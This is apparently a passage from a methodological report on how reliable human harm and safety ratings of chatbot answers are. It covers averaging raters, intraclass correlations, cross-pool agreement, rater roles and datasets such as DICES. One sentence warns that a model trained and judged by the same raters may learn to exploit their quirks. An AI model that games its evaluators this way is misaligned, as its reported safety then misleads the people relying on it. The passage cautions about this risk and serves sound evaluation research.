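Researchers can also make noisy ratings more reliable by averaging them. Suppose 30 percent of the variation in one rater's harm scores comes from real differences between the answers and 70 percent is noise, so the reliability is 0.30. Averaging three raters leaves the 30 parts of real variation alone and cuts the noise to a third, about 23 parts. The reliability of the average is 30 / 53.3, or 0.56. With ten raters, the noise falls to 7 parts and the reliability rises to 0.81. The general rule, for k raters and a single-rater reliability of r, is the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

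reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the Spearman–Brown formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had scored how similar the words in each pair were, and everyone who used the dataset used only the averages. The reliability was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of thirteen. Wong and Paritosh then collected two new sets of thirteen ratings per pair, and the agreement between the two sets of averages was 0.940. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how reliability rises with the number of raters.

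The formula applies to averages of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, which are more common in safety evaluations. For these votes, researchers have to collect a second set or simulate one by resampling the ratings they have. Averaging also reduces only the errors that raters don't share. For example, ten raters who know no chemistry could all score a dangerous cleaning tip as safe, and their average would be stable but wrong.

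Because averaging has such a large effect, a paper has to state which reliability it reports. In the usual notation for intraclass correlations, ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) are the absolute-agreement versions for one rater and for the average of k raters. ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) are the consistency versions, which ignore constant differences in strictness. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, set out guidelines for choosing among six such forms. Their example, which AgreeStat reprints, has four raters scoring six people. One rater's average score was 2.5 and another's was 7.67. The same 24 scores give all of these results:

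| | One rater | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness counts as disagreement | ICC(2,1) = 0.29 | ICC(2,4) = 0.62 |
| Strictness ignored | ICC(3,1) = 0.71 | ICC(3,4) = 0.91 |

With enough raters, the reliability of their average rating will look excellent for almost any data. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports scores from 265 people who judged the accuracy of six items. Reliability was 0.31 for a single rater, ICC(2,1), and 0.99 for the average across raters, ICC(3,k).

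Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, report reliability both for a single rater and for the average of three. Three people rated each of 60 interpretations that five language models had written of interview excerpts. Reliability was 0.49 to 0.55 for one rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The higher figures are the relevant ones because Han and colleagues used the averages in their analysis. But they chose the ICC(3) forms, although the three raters came from a team of four and changed from item to item. A strict rater could have lowered the average for only some interpretations, and ICC(3) would not count that as disagreement.

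A paper should report the reliability of the kind of labels its claim rests on. If three raters scored every answer and the paper uses their average, it should report the reliability of the average. If three raters scored only a shared sample and one person labelled each remaining answer, it should report the reliability of a single rater, because the figure for the average would make the labels look much better than they are. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both, since the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the figure for the average describes the finished data.

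### A second pool of raters

All of these coefficients measure agreement among people whom one team recruited, usually in one place and with one set of instructions. Cross-replication reliability, which Wong and colleagues introduced, measures agreement between two separate pools that label the same items. It has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha:

cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

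Researchers calculate the observed disagreement by pairing each rating from one pool with each rating of the same item from the other pool and finding how often the two differ. For the expected disagreement, they pair ratings across the pools regardless of item. Suppose one pool calls 30 percent of responses harmful and the other calls 20 percent harmful. Ratings paired at random across the pools will differ 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 38 percent, of the time. If the pools' ratings of the same response differ 19 percent of the time, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.19 / 0.38, or 0.50.

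That value could be low because the two pools see things differently, or just because individual raters in both are inconsistent. Wong and colleagues therefore divide by the geometric mean of the agreement within each pool:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement in pool 1 × agreement in pool 2)

If agreement is 0.60 within both pools, the normalised value in the example is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that people disagree with the other pool no more than they disagree among themselves.

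Wong and colleagues applied this to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur watched the same videos and chose from the same 31 labels, on the same platform. Agreement within a city sometimes depended heavily on the city. For "contemplation", it was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. Comparisons between cities added something that none of the within-city figures could have revealed:

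| Label | Cities | Agreement within each | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in Mexico City agreed moderately about which faces looked contented, and raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed even more. But the two groups picked out different faces, and agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. A researcher with only one of these groups could not have detected the difference. For "awe", by contrast, raw agreement was very low both between the cities and within each, so the problem was mostly that awe is hard to label consistently anywhere.

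A developer whose own staff label harmful answers could use the same method by having outsiders relabel a random subset, with at least two ratings per answer. Wong and colleagues suggest a similar check for crowdsourced labels, with trusted experts as the second group of raters. They suspect collusion or instructions that oversimplify the task if the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the experts do.

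The method is less developed for rare harms. Wong and colleagues had not worked out confidence intervals for it or studied how it behaves when one label is very rare. The normalised value is also unstable when agreement within the pools is close to zero, because it is then one small, uncertain number divided by another.

### More items or more raters per item

Researchers can plan for random variation with a *power analysis*, which estimates how much data a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. In the running example, models A and B gave harmful answers to 12 and 8 percent of 500 requests. If those were the true rates and every label were correct, a standard test that treats the two sets of answers as independent would have about a 56 percent chance of detecting the difference. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the developer would need about 880 requests.

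Real labels aren't perfect, so the developer must also decide how many people should read each answer. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this with simulations based on real ratings. They simulated human scores, a model A whose scores came from the same distribution, and a slightly worse model B. They checked how much data it took to show that A was better, allowing for chance in both the items and the ratings. When they measured each model by the average gap between its scores and the human scores, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. That is at least 25,000 ratings in total, far more than most evaluations have.

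In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fixed the total number of ratings and varied how many raters judged each item. They simulated ratings as categories instead of scores, with response patterns fitted to five sets of real labels. Model A again behaved exactly like the human raters. Model B had the same response pattern, except that random noise replaced part of it. Pandita and colleagues tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

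The best division depended mainly on the measure of success. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the most common human label. *Total variation* compares the full spread of labels, so it distinguishes a comment that 60 percent of people find toxic from one that 95 percent do. With a noise level of 30 percent, these were the smallest budgets that reliably separated the models:

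| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings (raters per item) | Total variation: total ratings (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item was best in four of the five cases. Adding raters per item meant fewer items within the same budget. It also helped the worse model, because taking the most common of many labels hides occasional noise. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, model A beat model B 86 percent of the time with one rater per item and 41 percent with 100.

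In a summary of the work for a wider audience, *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), write that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. The exception is comparisons with the majority vote, for which they recommend more items. A harm rate based on majority votes seems closer to that exception than to the general advice.

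The very high rater counts in the last column are also a reason for caution. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments, and with 240 raters, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items can work in the simulation because the noise affects model B to the same degree on every item, but real models have particular weaknesses. If model B fails mostly on requests framed as stories, eight requests could easily miss the problem, however many people read the answers. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not test their results on newly collected data.

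Evidence from real ratings also favours more items, at least for small numbers of raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, studies that rated each document once ranked translation systems more consistently than studies that gave half as many documents two ratings each.

The simulations by Homan and by Pandita left out something important. They treated every rating as if it came from a new person, but a strict rater is strict on every item. If each of R raters judges answers from both models, the variance of the measured difference between the models is roughly

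variation between items / N + variation between raters / R + remaining noise / (N × K)

where N is the number of items and K the number of ratings per item. The middle term is about how much raters differ in the gap they see between the models. A rater who is equally strict with both does little harm. But if some raters object to model B's jokes and others don't, adding items won't help. Only more raters will.

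Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters by resampling real ratings instead of generating artificial ones. They again compared a model A that matched the human raters with a model B in which they had randomly changed some of the responses. In one version, they drew new raters for each item, which ignores who gave which rating. In the others, they kept track of raters. For 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all judged, they drew one set of raters and used it for every conversation. For the toxic comments, which people had labelled in batches of 20, they drew raters batch by batch.

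With 30 percent of model B's responses changed, the simulation needed 500 ratings to show a difference in accuracy on the toxic comments when it ignored raters' identities, and 2,500 when it tracked them. On the chatbot conversations, it needed 5,000 ratings either way, but tracking identities raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045. With 20 percent changed, the simulation gave a significant result at 25,000 ratings when it ignored identities, but when it tracked them it gave no significant result even at 50,000, the largest budget tested.

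The exact figures depend on reusing a limited set of people and items, which Pandita and colleagues acknowledge is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. The effect is in the direction the variance formula predicts. A significance test that doesn't account for who rated what will often understate the uncertainty, and readers can correct it only if the researchers release an anonymous rater identifier with each rating. Public datasets often omit these identifiers.

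### A new draw of raters

Readers can judge a claimed difference between models by asking whether it would hold if different people had done the rating. Models A and B differ by 4 percentage points. If the choice of requests were the only source of chance variation, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.3 to 7.7 points, which just excludes zero.

Now suppose the paper also reports the gap according to each of its three raters, and the gaps are 1, 4 and 7 points. All three raters found model A more harmful, but three people are a very small sample. Even with an unlimited number of requests, the 95 percent interval for the average gap among all such raters would run from about −3.5 to 11.5 points, which includes zero. If ten raters had the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 1.9 to 6.1 points, and the claim would be much safer.

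Readers who have the individual ratings can run the test directly. They draw a new set of requests at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and do the same for the raters, keeping all of each chosen rater's labels together. Then they recalculate the gap and repeat the process a few thousand times. If model B often comes out worse, the ratings don't support the claim. This works badly with three raters, since one draw in nine will pick the same person three times and the results will understate the true uncertainty. A paper should therefore report how many different people took part, as well as how many rated each item, because three ratings per answer could come from a pool of three people or three hundred.

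Researchers who can't release individual ratings can report each rater's harm rate for each model as a useful substitute. Without either, a reader can't tell whether differences in harm rates come from the models or the raters.

Resampling can only simulate drawing new raters from the same pool. In the facial-expression study, a finding about contentment could have held up in any number of new samples from Mexico City and still failed in Kuala Lumpur. If a developer's own employees rated the answers, a claim about what the public would consider harmful needs ratings from members of the public.

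## When raters disagree for a reason

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a five-day fasting plan and the chatbot provides one. Two raters call the answer harmless and one calls it harmful. The third rater may have clicked the wrong button. The instructions may not have said whether to judge the user's request or only the chatbot's answer. The conversation may leave out something important, such as whether the user has an eating disorder. Or all three may have understood the task, but the third judged the answer differently because they treat eating disorders for a living or believe that chatbots should never help people fast.

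Raters can disagree because of carelessness, unclear instructions, ambiguous items, or differing values or expertise. A majority vote treats all of these the same way, and an agreement coefficient doesn't show which of them caused the disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, divide the causes similarly and argue that each needs its own remedy. Raters who misunderstood the task need better training and checks, ambiguous rules need clearer wording, and when values differ, someone has to decide whose views to follow. Unclear rules and differing values can overlap, since anyone who clarifies a rule against "offensive language" has to decide what counts as offensive.

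### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Pattern in the ratings | Other evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater fails easy items or gives every item the same label | Very short rating times | Exclude the rater and report the rule for doing so |
| Unclear instructions | Raters split on a whole type of item | Comments; the split shrinks after rewording | Rewrite the instructions and collect new labels |
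| Ambiguous items | Raters of all kinds split on particular items | "Unsure" answers; the split shrinks with more context | Add context or accept that the item has no single answer |
| Values or expertise | The same people differ in the same direction on many items | Reasons given in interviews; the split survives clearer instructions | Decide whose judgment counts and keep the individual labels |

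Screening for raters who often disagree with everyone else can catch careless ones, but it also flags attentive people with uncommon views. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite research on machine-learning practitioners who couldn't distinguish minority opinions from labels that ignored the instructions, and recommend checks that don't depend on agreement with other raters. Researchers can include control items on which no reasonable person would differ, set qualification tasks, or repeat items to see whether raters give the same answer.

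Comments can reveal that raters are answering different questions. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The instructions told raters to prioritise the image, but many of the 5,372 comments were about the prompt. One rater wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A rater who held the same opinion but scored the image and prompt together would give a different rating. But comments give an incomplete picture, because a third of the raters left none.

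The same study shows how much a detail of the question can matter. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves and again for harm to others. Black raters' average was 0.39 points higher than White raters' for harm to themselves, but only 0.19 points higher for harm to others. If the researchers had asked "How harmful is this?", the apparent difference would have depended on whom the raters imagined being harmed.

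Raters' judgments also depend on what they think their labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited. A rater who expects a "harmful" label to get a user banned may likewise use it less often than one who expects it to go into a research dataset.

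Ambiguous items make careless raters harder to find. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, used many pairs of similar outputs in which neither was clearly better. The resulting low agreement made it hard to check the quality of the raters' work. An "unsure" option helps because it lets raters report that an item is unclear instead of guessing.

Differences in values or expertise should appear as a pattern across people. *GRASP* (2023) looks for such patterns by comparing how much members of a group agree with each other with how much they agree with everyone else. It uses a *permutation test*, which shuffles the group labels among the raters many times and counts how often a random grouping produces an equally large difference. If this rarely happens, the groups probably differ systematically, but the test doesn't show why. Fleisig and colleagues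 mention Venezuelan image labellers whose apparent errors came from English words that cover a slightly different set of objects from their Spanish translations. A permutation test could have detected that difference, but a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a difference in values.

### Safety ratings from 123 people

Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item for this kind of analysis. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each read the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For each conversation, they answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of unsafe.

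Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal. Just over 60 percent of their ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

The company's own safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority vote on 34 percent of them. The experts called a conversation unsafe when the majority called it safe in 30 percent of cases, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. Using expert labels instead of the majority vote therefore raises the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points, far more than the gap between many pairs of models. The experts may have been stricter, or they may have known rules that the raters didn't, since they also write the raters' guidelines. Majority voting probably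 widened the gap too, because a conversation that 45 percent of raters called unsafe would still count as safe.

Latine raters agreed with each other most by a measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used a statistical model to predict DICES ratings from raters' characteristics. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Race and ethnicity had no clear effect alone, but did in combination with gender or with the severity of the harm. South Asian women, for example, were more likely than White raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Reporting results only by race could have missed these differences. However, the model with these combinations predicted ratings about as well as a simpler one without them.

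Oesterling and colleagues tried to work out the rules each DICES rater was following. They used a language model to mark features of each conversation, such as "user asks for advice" or "model changes the subject". For each rater, a program then searched for short combinations of features that predicted the rater's "unsafe" labels. Finally, they compared each rater's rules with rules derived the same way from the experts' labels.

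Some raters' rules depended on what the *user* had said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others called a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful statement, or if it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the instructions allowed either view. They also found differences between groups. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college degree tended to call it unsafe, and those with a high school education or less tended to call it safe.

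Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on a case with a known answer. They had one language model act as two raters, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, and the rules recovered the difference. When they applied the method to five ordinary language models acting as raters, the rules matched 71 to 83 percent of new labels, though people may be harder to predict. Their DICES analysis seems to include all 123 raters, even the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may be carelessness.

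Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their rules describe what raters disagree about, but not why. A rater who marks conversations with racist users as unsafe may have misread the task, or may believe that a polite reply to a racist is unsafe in itself. A direct way to tell which would be to explain the task again and see whether the rater's labels change.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

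Experts don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised using the rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight scales, without knowing which model had written them. The scales included the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

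Reliability for a single rater, ICC(2,1), was 0.269 when the researchers pooled all eight scales, and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the individual scales. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the pooled figure only to 0.525. On the two harm scales, reliability may have been low partly because scores differed little between answers. One psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both.

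In Jafari and colleagues' study, disagreement was also greatest on some of the topics where a bad answer could do the most damage. Ratings typically differed from the three psychiatrists' average for the same answer by 0.60 points when the answer risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, but its 95 percent interval, 0.02 to 0.26, excludes zero.

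Disagreement also varied between models. On the scale for the chatbot's limits, the typical distance was 0.92 for GPT-5's answers and 0.76 for Grok-4's. A paper that compares models should therefore report agreement separately for each one.

The interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score, 4.19. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and averaged 3.76. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and averaged 3.64. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that neither better measurement nor adjudication would resolve the disagreement.

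Their best example is the scale for the chatbot's limits, on which Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater C wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. The disagreement could come from different values, but also from the rubric. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", while a 2 is for answers that both lack a disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Rater C may just have taken the wording about disclaimers more literally. Scoring disclaimers and overstepping separately would show how much disagreement remained.

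Krippendorff's alpha on this scale was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. A consistent difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If Rater A always gave a 4 and Rater C always gave a 2, their scores for the same answer would always differ, while two scores drawn from the whole pool would sometimes match. The ICC of 0.087 is low but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended slightly to rise and fall together.

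In the rubric published by Jafari and colleagues, a 5 on the harm scales means *no* foreseeable harm. Yet they take Rater C's high scores to mean that this rater saw the most potential for harm, which fits their picture of a consistently strict rater. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, Rater C considered the answers the least harmful.

The study is good evidence that trained experts can apply different standards consistently, even after practising together, but weaker evidence that clearer instructions wouldn't have helped. Only three psychiatrists took part, and each rated every answer once. They explained their reasoning only afterwards, and Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Still, averaging the scores would hide a real difference. Rater A's average on the chatbot's limits was 3.8 and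 Rater C's was 2.1, so the midpoint of about 3 wouldn't represent the standard either of them used.

### What the raters are there to do

Whether a dissenting rater has made a mistake depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have in training a model. The same roles exist in evaluations.

Raters may *extend the designers' judgment*. The designers know what they want but can't label everything themselves, so raters try to answer as the designers would. If company policy prohibits fasting plans longer than three days, the rater who called the five-day plan harmful was right, and the designers can overrule the other two.

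Raters may also *provide evidence*, sometimes about a fact, such as whether five days without food would injure a healthy adult. If raters disagree about that, someone is wrong, and it could be the majority. In other cases, researchers want to know what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. If 30 percent do, that is the result, and the disagreement is not an error.

Finally, raters may *hold authority* as members of a public. They act as a kind of small legislature that decides how the system should behave, and a rater who dissents has been outvoted. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election. Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees, at least implicitly, to accept their decisions.

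Coyne's account has implications for what a paper should disclose:

| Role | What dissent means | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A departure from the designers' view | The policy, how the designers screened raters, and how often raters matched the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Someone is mistaken | The raters' relevant knowledge, whether they worked independently, and their accuracy on items with known answers |
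| Evidence about a community's views | A real division of opinion | Which community, how the researchers sampled it, and the full spread of answers |
| Authority | A vote on the losing side | How the developer chose the raters, the voting rule, and whether the developer could overrule them |

Coyne considers agreement coefficients appropriate when raters extend the designers' judgment or give evidence about a fact, and "clearly out of place" in the other cases. A low kappa is not a defect in a survey of a divided community. Researchers still have to show that the raters paid attention, because random clicking also produces a spread of answers. They should also show that a new sample from the same community would give a similar spread.

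Many papers don't specify what role their raters have. Raters who are told only to judge whether an answer is "harmless" must decide for themselves whether to apply company policy, their own knowledge or the standards of their community. They may choose differently, which Coyne thinks may partly explain the low agreement in much RLHF research. Developers can also claim one role and use another. For example, a company might say that its raters represent the public but remove those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such a company can appear to have handed over responsibility for its decisions while keeping control of them.

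Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality being judged. Company staff can reasonably decide a chatbot's tone, but people with medical knowledge should judge whether it gives the right dose of a medicine. If a single "harm" score covers both wrong doses and offensive jokes, disagreement is hard to interpret because it could reflect either an error or a legitimate difference of opinion.

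### How selection can raise agreement

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, is an example of raters extending the designers' judgment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers selected contractors. They labelled a set of texts for sensitive content and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also compared candidates' rankings of model outputs with their own, scored answers that candidates had written, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. According to Coyne, the researchers used 75 percent agreement as a flexible cut-off and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences".

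Suppose researchers apply such a cut-off to a test of 100 items. Every candidate answers 60 of the items as the researchers do. On the other 40, half the candidates share the researchers' view and half take the opposite one. Two candidates chosen at random will agree on 80 percent of the items on average. Those who take the opposite view match the researchers on only 60 percent, so the cut-off excludes them all. The remaining candidates agree with each other on every item, so agreement has risen by 20 percentage points, although no rater became more careful and nobody improved the instructions.

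This kind of selection makes sense if the aim is to apply OpenAI's standards consistently, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence about anyone else's. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes screening for agreement, both among raters and with experts, as standard. But Coyne reports that in a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. Agreement figures from the two projects would therefore mean different things. Papers should report how many candidates were rejected and on what grounds, and ideally how well the candidates agreed before screening.

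Using the same raters to train and evaluate a model adds to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this "perilous". A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, possibly by exploiting their quirks.

### One label or many

Researchers who take a *perspectivist* approach treat disagreement between raters as information and try to keep it in the data. They can publish each rater's labels, or at least the share of raters who chose each answer. A majority vote labels an answer "harmless" whether 5 percent or 45 percent of raters call it harmful. With the individual labels, readers can tell these cases apart and check whether a claim about two models would hold under a different voting rule.

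A majority vote also drops labels selectively, because it always removes the less popular ones. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had rules that flagged some conversations the overall majority called safe. A safety filter trained on the majority labels could not learn from those objections.

The need to make one decision is a weak reason to publish only one label. A chatbot either provides the fasting plan or doesn't, and a company either releases a model or holds it back. But the company can keep all the labels and still block any answer that, say, 30 percent of raters call harmful. Others can then see the threshold and argue about it. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, accept that a single output is sometimes unavoidable, but they point out that some conflicts disappear on closer inspection. If one rater prefers an answer because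 it is concise and another prefers a different answer because it isn't discriminatory, a third answer could satisfy both. Many safety decisions have no such solution.

Fleisig and colleagues criticize some perspectivist assumptions, including that demographic groups explain most disagreement. They cite a study of hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did little to predict raters' labels, and another that found no significant gender differences on several tasks. In their own earlier work, race helped predict hate speech labels but gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and their opinions about whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal. They therefore advise researchers to ask raters about whatever is likely to matter for the task, as well as about demographics.

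Group averages are a poor substitute for individual labels. Oesterling and colleagues say that their findings about groups can't be used to predict what any individual will think. They still suggest making safety policies more inclusive by adding the special rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. Because these rules can only mark more content as unsafe, this would give each of those groups a veto, and no group could argue that a policy was too strict. It could also turn raters' misunderstandings, such as judging the user instead of the chatbot, into policy.

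Demographic information is still useful for recruitment. Fleisig and colleagues argue that researchers should hear from people of different backgrounds even if those people often agree. To show that they did so, researchers need some record of who took part, as far as the raters' privacy allows.

Perspectivists also need to decide which disagreements to keep. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which raters could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They observe that researchers studying toxicity or alignment often don't state which answers they would count as reasonable. That range should be narrow for factual questions, such as whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, even if many raters get the answer wrong.

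Fleisig and colleagues recommend that a dataset's documentation cover how the researchers selected raters, how many items each rater labelled, which raters or labels the researchers removed and why, and what limits they set on acceptable answers. They also recommend releasing individual labels where possible. Including the labels of excluded raters, marked as such, also helps. Aroyo and colleagues did this with the 19 raters they removed from DICES, so anyone can check whether those raters were careless or just held unusual views.

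## Whether a rater has a stable and informed answer

Suppose the three raters who read the five-day fasting plan see the same conversation again a month later. The one who called it harmful now calls it harmless. This rater may never have had a view about fasting plans and may have picked a label because the form required one, in which case there was no minority opinion to preserve. Alternatively, each rater might give the same label every time without knowing whether five days without food is dangerous.

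Raters can agree even when their answers are unstable or uninformed. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They list "impossibility" as a source of bad labels, separate from error and ambiguity. For example, no rater can judge whether a fasting plan is safe for a user if the conversation doesn't mention the user's health.

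### Opinions that form when someone asks

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option changes survey results substantially. In decision experiments, people choose differently when an outcome is described as a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent mortality rate.

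Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories:

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Very different scores for the same trivial item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
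| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Similar scores over time and across wordings | Use it |

They regard these as regions of a spectrum, from ratings that carry no information about a person's values to ratings that carry a lot. Researchers can place a rating on this spectrum by repeating the item later, rewording it, changing the order of items, or comparing the rater's answers to related items. None of these tests can detect a rater who consistently understands the question differently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could pass every test.

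Unstable answers also make disagreement between raters harder to interpret. If raters repeat their own yes-or-no labels only 80 percent of the time, two raters with identical views will also agree with each other only about 80 percent of the time. Researchers therefore need to know how often raters repeat their own labels before attributing disagreement to differing values.

### Contradictions in two datasets

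Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that raters didn't see, and the instructions said there were no right or wrong answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

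Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. By that rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. For PRISM, the program compared the prompts but not the chatbots' replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies. So in about half of the pairs, people had given different scores to different replies, as they were supposed to. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9 percent for a pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs under the same rule, but this pool probably has the same problem.

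The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven differed in harmfulness. In one, the first prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. Raters scored the second 22.7 points higher on average. Under the 15-point rule, a rater who noticed the difference and scored the prompts that far apart counts as inconsistent. By the definitions in the appendix, in 106 of the 240 inconsistencies the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful. Many of the similar prompts were probably meant to differ, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two of them.

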